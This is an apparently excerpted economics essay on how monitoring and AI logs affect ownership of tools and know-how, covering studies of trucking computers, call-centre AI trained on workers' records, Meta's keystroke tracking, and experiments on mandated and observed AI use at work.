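### What on-board computers did to truck ownership

Some American truck drivers own their trucks, and others drive trucks owned by a company. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, used this difference to test what happens to ownership when an employer becomes able to observe how people work.

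A truck driver can speed, take a long break and still arrive on time. Speeding wears out the truck, and companies traditionally had little way of detecting it. A driver who owned the truck paid for the wear, so he had a reason to drive steadily. But driver ownership made scheduling harder. Companies usually arranged the return load while the truck was on the road, and an owner who disliked the load could refuse it and drive away. A company driver could quit too, but he would have to leave the truck and find his own way home.

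On-board computers solved only the first of these problems. The simpler type, a trip recorder that cost about $500, logged speed, acceleration and fuel use. A more expensive type also sent the truck's location to the company and let the dispatcher exchange messages with the driver. With these records, companies had less need for drivers to own their trucks, but haggling over return loads was as much of a problem as before. Baker and Hubbard therefore predicted that driver ownership would fall where trucks got the computers, especially on long hauls, where drivers had more opportunity to speed and rest.

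Their data came from US Census surveys of truck owners in 1987, when almost no trucks had on-board computers, and in 1992. The sample included 19,308 tractor-trailers from the first survey and 35,204 from the second. The surveys covered who drove each truck, how far it usually went, what trailer it pulled, what it carried and whether it had an on-board computer.

The two surveys did not follow the same trucks, so Baker and Hubbard sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans based in California. They then checked whether driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers. Of 3,676 groups with trucks in both years, only 426 had both drivers who owned their trucks and drivers who did not in each year, and the main estimates rely on those 426.

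Comparing changes removes fixed differences between groups, but something new could still have affected both ownership and computer use. For example, a busier market for return loads might have led companies to buy more trucks and more computers. As a check, Baker and Hubbard used the type of cargo to predict which groups would adopt computers. Companies that haul petroleum or chemicals have extra reasons to install them, such as satisfying insurers, and those reasons should not affect who owns the truck.

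The share of the trucks owned by drivers fell from 14.6 percent in 1987 to 10.1 percent in 1992. It fell more where more trucks had computers, and the link was stronger on long hauls. The link was also stronger for trailers that could easily pick up a return load, where driver ownership caused the most haggling. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and half of the drop to the computers. The lower figure comes from the simple comparison of groups and the higher one from the check using cargo.

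Fuel use suggests that the recorders also changed how people drove. On long hauls, company trucks with trip recorders went 0.29 miles further per gallon than company trucks without computers. Among trucks that drivers owned, the difference was 0.13 miles per gallon. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and there was no such gap for the more expensive computers.

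The ownership estimate reverses on short hauls, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to differences between trucks within the same group. When they measured the change in ownership in percentage points instead of odds, the overall link was not statistically significant. They point out that nearly half of the groups had no driver-owned trucks in either year, so the share could not fall, but the estimate is also imprecise for the 426 main groups. Preliminary data for 1992 to 1997 implied a smaller effect. The direction of the result is fairly convincing because it fits the theory on distance, return loads and fuel, but the claim of a quarter to a half is less secure.

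### What this implies for AI tools that keep logs

A company AI account keeps logs, so it can work rather like a trip recorder. Some companies hire freelancers with their own tools partly because they cannot watch how the work gets done. With logs, those companies would have a reason to hire employees instead and put them on company accounts. Baker and Hubbard expected similar changes in the professions, and thought closer monitoring by health insurers was already turning independent doctors into employees.

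Unlike a truck, an AI model doesn't wear out with hard use, so the care that comes with ownership matters less. Careless use mostly leads to large token bills or leaked documents. An employer can also learn quite a lot from a speed record about whether a driver looked after the truck, but much less from a list of prompts about whether a translator chose the right word for a valve.

Monitoring might give workers more freedom, depending on what it measures. By Holmström's reasoning, an employer that can measure results more precisely should tie pay more closely to results and impose fewer restrictions. The trip recorders measured how drivers drove, and drivers lost ownership of their trucks. Baker and Hubbard found in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* that the computers also affected whether companies with goods to ship used their own trucks. Functions that improved drivers' incentives favoured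 in-house fleets, while functions that improved the allocation of trucks favoured outside carriers. An AI system that checks the accuracy of finished translations could therefore have a very different effect from one that records every prompt.

Employers may overuse tools that they require workers to supply. Baker and Hubbard found no trucking arrangements in which drivers owned their trucks but signed away the right to refuse return loads. A company with that much control and no stake in the truck's value would have little reason to avoid work that was hard on the engine. Similarly, an employer that made staff do heavy AI work on their private accounts would have little reason to limit their usage bills.

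### Which parts of an AI tool are scarce

A vendor can license the same AI model to a worker and her employer at once. In the numerical example, neither side could then deny the other access to the model. The worker could use her skill with the same model elsewhere, and the employer could find someone else to use its connections. Both would invest, and the total gain would be 30, more than under sole ownership by either side.

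Separate licences do not give both sides the configuration, the logs or the company's data, so bargaining power depends more on those. They are also easy to copy, and are scarce only because an administrator or the law can prevent copying. If each side got a copy, both would usually still have a reason to invest. The exception is material that is valuable because competitors don't have it. If copies reached a competitor and cut the value of the employer's connections from 60 to 35, the employer would no longer spend 40 on them, and the total would fall to 10. So there is a good case for letting a departing translator keep her general instructions about style, but a much weaker one for letting her keep notes on customers' accidents.

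Hart and Moore also show that assets that are useless without each other should have the same owner. If the chef owned the yacht's galley and the skipper owned its hull, the tycoon would have to bargain with both before investing and would expect a third of the gain instead of half. Crimmins's proposal to divide an assistant's configuration between the organisation and the professional therefore works best for parts that are useful separately, and badly for instructions that make sense only alongside the company's document store.

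These models assume that everyone knows who owns what before they invest. *Generalized Disruption*, a paper on property rights and AI, argues that AI is unsettling ownership of the contestable inputs it uses. If nobody knows who owns the logs, both sides may invest less.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies the theory to access instead of ownership. In the model, a user wants an AI agent to act inside her account on someone else's platform. If the platform can block the agent at will, the user and the agent's supplier invest too little in making it work. If the user has an unconditional right to bring the agent, the supplier invests too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu favour a conditional right: the platform must admit any agent that passes a certified standard and may refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate the argument but do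 not estimate effects in any real dispute.

The model doesn't include employers or workers, but an employer that bans private AI tools from company systems is in much the same position as the platform. A certified standard might let staff bring their own assistants while still protecting the company against leaks.

### When know-how can move to headquarters

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies property-rights theory to AI and the control of work. It models a headquarters with local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. Each manager has knowledge of her neighbourhood, and her café is useless without it. If only she can hold that knowledge, she should own the café as well. Ownership would strengthen her incentive to learn, and headquarters would lose nothing because it could not use the café without her.

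AI changes this by turning know-how into records that headquarters can own. Headquarters can then coordinate the cafés, and in the model with two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. λ is the factor by which a manager's effort yields more when headquarters runs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of the normal yield she could get alone with her own café. If α is 0.2, the condition is met when coordination multiplies the yield by more than 1.6.

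The condition comes from comparing what a manager expects to gain from extra effort under each form of ownership. The bargaining rule averages over every order in which the parties could join, and gives a weight of one sixth to what she adds working with headquarters alone. Under central ownership, that part of her return is λ/6. If she owns the café, it is 1/6, plus α/2 for what she could earn without headquarters. Multiplying both returns by six gives λ and 1 + 3α.

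Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider how much information headquarters can process. With ten cafés and the same α, central ownership requires coordination to multiply the yield by about 2.5 if headquarters can handle only five cafés, but by about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Better AI favours central ownership in two ways, by recording local know-how and by helping headquarters use it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell shops when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. Its co-founder said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan", which echoes Taylor's separation of planning from execution. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite rising concentration in American retailing. This trend fits their model, but cheaper transport or weak competition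 policy could have contributed. They accept that local people may keep an advantage in rare situations, and they warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that know-how can also move the other way. In a franchise, much of the unwritten knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while a manual may already describe the local work. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without headquarters, and might not need the franchise.

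Know-how can move in either direction, but under different conditions. An employee on a company account passes some of her know-how to her employer by doing her job. She receives headquarters' know-how only if the employer shares it or a public model already contains it. Goldfarb's argument is therefore most convincing for general business skills and for people who can afford to set up on their own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument seems more convincing for know-how specific to one company.

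Their model gives each asset a single owner, but recorded know-how doesn't need a single owner. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine possible policies. Such protection could let a worker refuse some uses of her know-how after her employer had recorded it, which would restore part of the outside option she had when it existed only in her head.

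## Who owns the know-how that workplace AI records

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, café managers lose control of their cafés once AI turns what they know into records that headquarters can own. Many employers already have such records. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90 percent of US firms said they monitored their workers in some way. Three quarters collected data through that monitoring, and nine in ten of those gave workers no way to opt out. Employers used to use this data mainly to supervise workers. They can now also use it to train AI systems that do some of the same work, so it matters who may use the data and who gets paid for it.

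### From a recorded call to a company asset

Call centres are the clearest example, because they have long recorded conversations. Cullen and colleagues report that AI firms often ask a client for recordings of its top performers, and that labels on the transcripts can show how long a call took and whether a recognised top performer handled it. Engineers then fine-tune a model, continuing its training on the company's own examples until it imitates how these agents solve problems. The company then gives the assistant to its other agents. Ekelhart and colleagues describe one rollout to more than 5,000 support workers in which productivity rose by 15 percent on average, with novices and less skilled workers gaining the most.

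A company that uses AI to record an agent's know-how can keep a working copy of part of her expertise after she leaves. Previously, it could use that expertise only while it employed her.

The process can also start with a single correction. In Ekelhart and colleagues' example, an assistant drafts an unsuitable reply and a support worker replaces it with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs both versions and who made the change. A quality team approves the new reply as a model answer, and software indexes it so that the assistant can find it in similar cases. Engineers can also use the two versions, with the worker's marked as better, to train an adapter, a small add-on that changes how the model behaves. The next version of the assistant may include that adapter. Each step makes the worker's contribution harder to trace or remove, and a rule that deletes logs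 after ninety days does not affect a model already trained on them.

Other kinds of work leave usable records too. Some office software records an employee copying data between forms and then builds a bot that repeats the steps. The hospital system NYU Langone trained a medical AI model on ten years of notes by its doctors and nurses.

US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over this kind of data, so employers can largely set the terms in job contracts. Copyright's work-for-hire rule dates from a time when the finished report was the valuable thing and nobody collected the mouse clicks that went into it. *Data Rights for Workers* points out that nearly all recent data protection laws and proposals exclude workers.

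### What workers do when they find out

Cullen and colleagues tested whether people share less once they understand the process. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and randomly assigned each to watch one of two animated videos of about two minutes. Both videos described AI that handles customer calls, files expense reports and makes slides. Only the treatment video explained that such systems can learn from recordings of people doing these tasks, and that employers own the recordings.

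The researchers then asked how willing people were to share their skills with their employer. The last two rows of the table cover only the roughly six in ten people who said they had useful work information in those places.

| Unwilling to | Control group | Increase among those who saw the treatment video | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a recorded demonstration | 12.2% | 2.5 points | 0.24 |
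| Document their work in detail | 9.7% | 4.3 points | 0.03 |
| Accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 4.7 points | 0.07 |
| Share work-related personal messages | 18.2% | 5.7 points | 0.08 |
| Share work-related prompts from personal AI accounts | 17.9% | 6.1 points | 0.06 |

Averaged over these items, unwillingness rose from 12.8 to 17.2 percent, an increase of about a third, though most people who saw the treatment video did not object. The average effect is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but documentation is the only individual item with a significant effect. The video had no clear effect on whether people said they would work more slowly or less well under monitoring.

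The treatment video changed some opinions about ownership. Half of the control group agreed that an employer who pays for the work should also own its by-products, such as recordings, and 14 percent disagreed. The video nearly doubled the share who strongly disagreed, from 5.8 to 11.3 percent.

People who had seen the treatment video also rated three possible policies. The most popular was individual ownership, under which each worker could negotiate a price for her data or refuse to let the employer train AI on it. The paper's text gives support as about 70 percent, but its chart shows 63.8 percent in favour and 6.5 percent against. Collective ownership, under which everyone in a role decides and sells together, had 46.0 percent in favour and 16.6 percent against. A ban on using work data for AI had 45.7 percent in favour. These preferences were not very strong, since around seven in ten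 people would not give up any pay for the policies.

Nearly all of this measures what people say they would do, and refusing your boss is much harder than telling a researcher you would. The sample was also unusual, with 72 percent managing someone and 34 percent in a union, far above the national rate. In one question closer to a real decision, Cullen and colleagues asked participants for permission to use their survey answers to develop AI. About 95 percent of the control group agreed, and the treatment video lowered this by only 3 points.

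A March 2026 version of the paper adds better evidence. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the researchers offered 971 Prolific participants a $10 bonus for permission to use their past survey data. Of those who had learned that AI could train on such data, 41 percent declined, compared with 25 percent of the control group. Those who had learned this were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing pay.

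This shows that some people will give up real money to keep their data out of AI training. But the data were survey answers and the most anyone lost was $10, whereas an employee who stops documenting her work could lose a promotion. Oddly, a quarter of the control group refused a bonus, while only 5 percent had refused a similar request in 2025, so the wording of the offer probably matters a great deal.

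A smaller experiment looked at know-how closer to everyday work. AI companies now offer tools for writing "agent skills", files of instructions and examples that an AI agent follows for a recurring task. There is little evidence that employers order staff to write down their methods in such files, but *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to the idea. The 61 participants worked in human resources, marketing, sales or management, and each did a realistic task from their own field. For example, a human resources specialist had to respond to an employee who complained about a manager but wanted nothing put on file. Participants explained their reasoning and discussed the case with two simulated colleagues. An AI model then turned all this into a draft skill file.

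Of the 31 people who heard that other professionals would reuse the material, 30 agreed to share it. Of the 30 who heard that AI systems would reuse it, 23 agreed. The second group also expected to lose more control and influence by sharing. Only eight people refused across both groups, so the true size of the gap is very uncertain. Most people in each group agreed to share, even though they could refuse without consequence. An employee whose manager is waiting for the file has much less freedom to refuse.

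### Why hiding know-how can be rational

Cullen and colleagues explain withholding with a model in which a company employs the same workers over two periods. A worker's output equals the knowledge she puts into the job, up to her full skill, θ. The company records her work in the first period, and by the second it has an AI of quality α. The value of α is the output the company could get from her job without her, either from the AI alone or from an unskilled person using it. When she and the company bargain over pay, she gets a fraction γ of what they gain by agreeing.

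Without AI, an unfilled job produces nothing, so the worker earns γθ in each period. If the company owns an AI trained on staff records, an unfilled job still produces α, and her pay in the second period falls to γ(θ − α), or to zero if the AI is at least as good as she is. As in property-rights theory, pay depends on outside options, but here the worker creates the company's outside option by doing her job.

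Suppose θ is 100, γ is one half, and the AI can reproduce 60 percent of whatever the best worker revealed. If everyone works openly, α is 60 and second-period pay is 20, instead of 50 without AI. If everyone hides half of what they know, α is 30 and second-period pay is 35. Hiding raises each worker's pay by 15, which is worthwhile if she would put up with the trouble and awkwardness for less than that. The company loses output in the first period and gets a worse AI, and if it expects this, it will pay less from the start.

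A worker can protect her pay by hiding know-how from the AI only if no equally skilled colleague has shown it everything. The same office could therefore end up with everyone hiding their know-how or with everyone working openly.

In the most extreme case, workers lose nothing by hiding their know-how, and the AI never outperforms a person. Everyone then contributes nothing in the first period, and both the workers and the company end up worse off than if AI did not exist. This won't happen exactly, because nobody can do a full day's work without revealing something, but it shows why a company might benefit from a binding promise not to train AI on its staff's records.

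A ban on recording would remove workers' reason to hide their know-how, but would also give up any gains from the AI. Individual ownership removes that reason while keeping the AI. The company can train only on the records of workers it has reached a deal with, so revealing more never lowers a worker's own pay. However, this arrangement can harm her colleagues.

### Two translators with the same records

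Suppose the pump company from earlier employs two equally skilled translators, and either one's records are enough to train an AI that raises the output of each job from 100 to 120. The records are then worth 40 to the company. If one translator refuses to license hers, the company can use her colleague's and still gain 40, so she can't charge anything for her license. The same is true of her colleague. If they negotiate together, the company would lose the full 40 if they refused, so if they have as much bargaining power as the company, they get 20 between them.

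The full model is harsher, because the AI also weakens each translator's position when she bargains over her wage:

| Second period | Total output | Pay per translator | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Company owns the records | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Each translator owns her own records | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Translators own the records and bargain together | 240 | 60 | 120 |

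When each translator owns only her own records, the company can respond to a refusal by letting her go and using an AI trained on her colleague's records. The AI produces 120 in her job, so she has nothing to bargain with and does no better than if the company owned everything. If both translators bargain together, failing to agree leaves the company with no translators and no AI, so the bargaining is over the whole 240. The company also ends up 20 better off than it was without AI.

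The model produces a wage of zero because it assumes that workers could earn nothing elsewhere, so the figure is not a forecast. Cullen and colleagues' proof that individual ownership can leave every worker worse off also requires at least three workers. With only two, the company would pay extra in the first period to make sure it had a second set of records, which in this example raises first-period pay from 50 to 85. Each translator still earns less over the two periods than she would have without AI, 85 instead of 100.

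The result depends heavily on how much the records overlap. If ten translators each know a different product, and each one's records add 12 to an AI worth 120 in total, each would earn 60 by bargaining alone, the same as in a joint deal. If each one's records added only 9, the AI would be worth 90, less than a human translator, and would not raise anyone's output. It could still cut wages, because each translator would earn only 9.50 by bargaining alone when the other nine sets of records gave the company a fallback worth 81.

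The 2025 survey has a small piece of evidence for this kind of competition. Participants named their price for taking a 100-minute survey that would help build an AI model of their answers. Some, chosen at random, also read that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high. In the control group, the average price was $49 without this warning and $37 with it. Among those who had seen the treatment video, it was $63 without the warning and $42 with it, so the warning reduced the gap between the two groups from $14 to $5.

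*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) makes the same argument about information in general. Because copying costs almost nothing, the price of information in a competitive market tends towards zero. Companies already buy data from individuals on a large scale. In March 2026, the delivery company DoorDash launched an app that pays its couriers to film household chores for AI and robotics training, according to PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. DoorDash has eight million couriers in the United States, and their films of the same chore are much alike, so no courier can hold out for higher pay.

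### What joint ownership would require

In the model, the union is a single bargainer that adds up its members' interests and divides the money without difficulty. In a real workforce, a top agent's calls are worth far more than a new recruit's, and the top agent may not see why the two should get equal shares. Cullen and colleagues accept that this could cause serious conflict. They also note that the legal basis for workers' ownership is hard to define, since workers usually create the records with their employer's equipment and intellectual property.

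Defection could be a bigger problem. The pump company keeps 120 under the joint deal. If one translator licenses her records alone, the total is 240 even if her colleague refuses. The company could therefore offer her up to 120, twice what the joint deal pays her. Records from a former translator or a contractor, or an AI vendor's general model, might serve the company equally well. Joint ownership of interchangeable records works only if it covers nearly everyone who could supply them.

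The model also assumes that when workers refuse, their data drop out of the AI. This is unrealistic after training because, as Ekelhart and colleagues point out, methods for making an AI forget one person's contribution are unreliable and retraining it from scratch is expensive. But a company can delete a whole adapter, and a joint refusal could require it to do so, which is a practical argument for collective rights.

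Any such right depends on knowing whose work was used and where. Ekelhart and colleagues want systems to record from the beginning who contributed an item, for what purpose, how confidential it is and which later models used it. Reconstructing this information after a dispute starts is far harder. Employers also need these records to show that a departing worker's files contain no client material.

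In the model, the AI also costs nothing to build, which makes joint ownership look better than it is. The pump company gains only 20 from the AI under joint ownership, although the AI raises output by 40. If the AI cost 30 to build, the company would not build it, and everyone would miss out. This is the hold-up problem with the employer as the victim. The translators could solve it by agreeing in advance to share the cost, but that requires trust, which workers worried about being replaced may not have.

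Individual ownership still does not work for people whose records are interchangeable. But these points mean that collective ownership needs broad membership and an agreement made before training begins, both of which the model assumes.

### Meta's tracking programme

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to record how they used their computers. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional snapshots of the screen, according to eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training* (2026). Meta said it was doing this because its AI models were good at coding but still bad at ordinary computer use, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. RTÉ reported that the software tracked staff across hundreds of websites, including Google, LinkedIn and Slack. According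 to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff when the programme began, "There is no option to opt out."

Meta employees objected that the tracking software could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared they were training their replacements, and in May the company cut 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* also lists everyday complaints, such as drained laptop batteries and a surge in internet use for people working from home.

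By early June, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition asking Meta to scrap its keystroke-tracking programme. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* that Meta responded by letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and allowing some people to opt out entirely. The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures.

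On 18 June, Meta learned that employees across the company could open the collected data. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, says a first attempt to fix the flaw failed. Meta then suspended the programme. A spokesperson said the company had no indication that any employee had improperly looked at the data. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in mid-September that the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it came back. Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any models on them.

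The petition won a pause button and some exemptions, but the company suspended the programme only after the leak. The protests may have contributed to the suspension, since a company facing an angry workforce may have more reason to stop when something goes wrong, but it is hard to say how much. Roughly 2.5 percent of the staff who remained after the job cuts signed the petition, though the share was higher among the US employees whom the programme covered.

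The call-centre companies wanted recordings of their best people, but Meta could use recordings of almost anyone for its stated purpose. One person's way of choosing from a dropdown menu is about as useful as another's, so these records are nearly as interchangeable as those in the translators' example. An optional programme would protect the privacy of anyone who stayed out, but it would give them little bargaining power, because Meta could do without them if enough others volunteered. An individual right to opt out is therefore a poor remedy if employees are worried about replacement.

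### Should the law protect expertise?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose addressing this problem by giving workers intellectual property rights in their expertise. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, lists the proposal under the label "expertise theft". Legal ownership of their capabilities and creative output is meant to give workers more control over how others use their knowledge, and to make that knowledge less of a commodity.

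Acemoglu and two fellow economists distinguish tools that make workers or equipment more productive, automate tasks, level expertise, or create new tasks. They regard only the last kind as unambiguously good for workers, because it creates demand for new human skills. An AI assistant that passes on the best workers' methods levels expertise. It helps novices do better work but also makes the experts easier to replace.

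The first difficulty with the proposal is that novices gained the most from the call-centre assistant, and a veto for the top agents could have taken those gains away. Workers have always learned from more skilled colleagues without paying a licence fee. If a way of calming an angry customer became somebody's property, lawmakers would have to explain why a trainee at the next desk may copy it but an AI system may not. A company copying a method to thousands of desks at once is clearly different, but a general right over expertise would not automatically make that distinction.

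Expertise also rarely has a clear owner. A worker learns from her colleagues, her customers and the training her employer paid for. Ekelhart and colleagues conclude that this rules out any simple claim of individual ownership, and they regard the employer's interest as equally real. A former employer might even use a property right in expertise against a worker, by claiming to own part of what she knows.

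A right that workers can sign away might achieve little. Employers already define data rights in job contracts, so they could add a clause that transfers the new right on the first day of work. Few applicants would turn down a job over it. And if each worker held the right separately, companies could buy it cheaply from whoever asked for the least, as in the translators' example. *Data Rights for Workers* makes a related criticism of data protection law. It argues that the law would do little for workers even if it covered them, because the law treats each person as an individual consumer.

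The case for some protection is still strong, because under the present rules the people whose skill makes an assistant valuable have no claim to the gain. A narrower right would avoid most of these objections. It would cover recordings and other work data but not skills in general, so trainees could keep learning from their colleagues. The workforce would hold the right jointly and exercise it before an assistant is trained, and no one could sign it away when hired. Screen actors won a partly similar right in their 2023 contract, which stops studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. They had a union that could bargain for it, but most people whose employers record their work have no such union.

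## Experiments and usage logs on required and monitored AI use

Workers without a union usually have to respond on their own when their employer makes a rule about AI. They can follow it, only appear to follow it, or change how they work while someone is watching. Researchers have measured some of this behaviour in company records and randomised experiments.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on a usage mandate, from a Chinese medical-device company it calls MedTech Corp. On 1 March 2025, the company gave an AI assistant to about 5,000 staff in sales, research, technical support and administration. The assistant ran on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and MedTech had trained them further on its own technical documents and customer records. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital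 visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. After a month, only 14.8 percent of staff had ever sent it a query.

On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered everyone to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short would get a formal warning, and repeat offenders would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. The share of staff who had ever used the assistant rose 31 percentage points in one month, to 46 percent by the end of April. It reached 59.1 percent by the end of June, so about four in ten employees had still sent nothing after three months under threat of a fine. The order covered every branch at once, so there is no comparison group, and some people might have tried the assistant eventually anyway, but no other explanation for the jump in April is obvious.

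The MedTech staff who did use the assistant rarely went far past the quota of 200 queries a month. Among people with any queries in a given month, 12 percent sent exactly 200 and 95 percent sent no more than 220. They also left many of their queries until late in the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3 percent of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7 or 8 percent. Usage looks very different without such a quota. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, 17.9 percent of the agents with access to an assistant never used it, 6.2 percent used it in every chat, and the rest varied widely.

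Gong and colleagues had the full text of every query. They counted a query as repeated if the same employee had sent an identical one earlier that month, and they used an AI model to judge whether each query was related to the employee's job. The model's labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000 queries. By these measures, 31 percent of queries under the 200 target were repeated or off-task.

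The real share of wasted queries could be higher, because an employee could pass the test by changing one word of an old question or by asking a work question she already knew the answer to. Some repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better reply, but repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline, which suggests that most were not.

MedTech had the same problem as Wells Fargo. Managers could dictate how many queries employees sent, but employees still decided what to write in them.

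### What happened when the target fell to 100

Branches complained that 200 queries a month took too much time. In July headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at what people were asking. It told the branches in a memo rather than a formal notice, and they interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched to the new target immediately, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old one in December. The assistant's screen showed staff only their running total, so they relied on their local personnel office to tell them the target.

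This muddle allowed Gong and colleagues to use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in branches that switched with the change over the same months in branches that had not. Suppose average use falls from 100 queries to 60 in a branch that switches and, because of a public holiday, from 100 to 90 in one that doesn't. The design subtracts the second fall from the first and estimates that the lower target reduced use by 30 queries. It assumes that both branches would have followed the same path if neither had switched. Nobody can prove that, but use and sales had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch.

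| Outcome, per employee per month | Effect of lowering the target |
|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer (a 30 percent drop) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer |
| Other, work-related queries | 2.7 fewer (not statistically significant) |
| Queries with the top score for work relevance | 11.5 more |
| Sales, for sales staff only | 7 percent higher |

About 90 percent of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. Work-related queries changed little on average because two groups moved in opposite directions. People who had come close to 200 queries in at least one month under the old target cut about 20 work-related queries a month and 39 repeated or off-task ones. Everyone else sent about 14 more work-related queries and 13 fewer repeated or off-task ones. So the old, higher target had led people to send some queries that at least looked useful, but Gong and colleagues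 could not tell whether they were, because they could not see what people did with the replies.

The estimated 7 percent sales gain comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 14 percent. The result doesn't depend on any one branch, but its size is hard to explain. Salespeople sent about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month, which at two minutes each would save them less than an hour. Gong and colleagues also measured how sales moved with these queries from month to month, and that relationship implies a gain of only about 0.7 percent. The end-of-month rush may have been very disruptive, or people may have worked better once they had less pointless work to do. The 7 percent estimate may also be too high, though the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

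No branch went back to having no target. The study therefore compares a high quota with a lower one, both backed by a fine, and doesn't show whether a mandate works better than free choice. Under the lower quota, people still sent many queries just to meet the target, with 11 percent of active users sending exactly 100 queries and 18 percent of queries repeated or off-task. The only voluntary period in the data is the first month, when the assistant was new and few people had tried it.

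### When an evaluator can see who relies on AI

MedTech's staff used AI more than they needed to because the company tracked how much they used it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports an experiment in which being observed led freelancers to use AI less than they should have.

Almog hired 450 experienced freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. After choosing a category, they saw a recommendation from an AI model, which they knew was right 85 percent of the time. If it differed from their answer, they could switch to it or keep their original choice. The job paid $10, and an HR specialist would score everyone to help decide which 30 percent to invite back at double the pay.

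For a randomly chosen third of the freelancers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the freelancers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. The specialist therefore had no official reason to penalize anyone for using AI.

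Freelancers whose reliance on the AI was private switched to its answer on 30.5 percent of images, compared with 26.2 percent for those whose reliance was visible. Final accuracy was 79.1 percent in the private group and 76.4 percent in the visible group. The visible group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate, and they were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly cancelled 14 percent of the private group's switches in the data, that group's benefit from the AI fell to almost exactly the visible group's.

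Even the private group didn't use the AI enough. Accepting every recommendation would have given 85 percent accuracy, and only about a quarter of the group did better than that.

The freelancers seem to have worried mainly about looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose a compliment to appear in their public feedback. In the private group, 11.9 percent chose one about confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8 percent in the visible group, who were told that the feedback would also disclose their AI use. Telling some freelancers that the specialist already knew of their good track record made no difference.

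Their worry was probably justified. Almog later asked 93 of the rehired freelancers, who had recently faced the same scrutiny, to score other workers' profiles. They earned more if the workers they favoured turned out to be accurate. The freelancers added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on AI.

### Why one record deters use and another inflates it

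Almog's model helps explain why visibility had opposite effects in the two studies. In the model, a worker switches to the AI's answer if her confidence in her own answer is below κ − λ, where κ is the chance that the AI is right and λ is the penalty she expects for relying on it a little more, measured in points of accuracy. If nobody can see her reliance, λ is zero and she switches whenever her confidence is below κ, which is 85 percent here.

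If she expects the penalty the freelancers themselves applied, 0.36, she will switch only if she was less than 49 percent sure. So if she was 60 percent sure that the blurred shape was a bear, she will take the AI's advice in private but ignore it when the specialist is watching.

A reward for using AI makes λ negative. If λ is −0.10, the worker will give up answers she was 90 percent sure of, because agreeing with the AI is worth more to her than being right. Accuracy is highest when λ is zero, so both rewards and penalties for visible AI use reduce accuracy. MedTech's fine for not using AI worked like a reward for using it, and technology companies that rank staff by AI use give them a similar incentive.

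The model only partly fits MedTech. The freelancers could change their recorded reliance only by changing their answers, but MedTech's staff could send a pointless query, ignore the reply and carry on as before. The quota therefore probably inflated the record much more than it changed how people worked. A measure that is harder to fake, such as the share of AI-drafted replies that staff send unedited, might well be worse, because staff would have to send customers bad drafts to meet the target.

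An employee may also face both pressures if her company sets a quota for AI use and her colleagues think less of people who rely on AI. She could meet the quota with trivial questions and keep quiet about the AI she uses for important work. The company's logs would then be unreliable evidence of where AI is helping.

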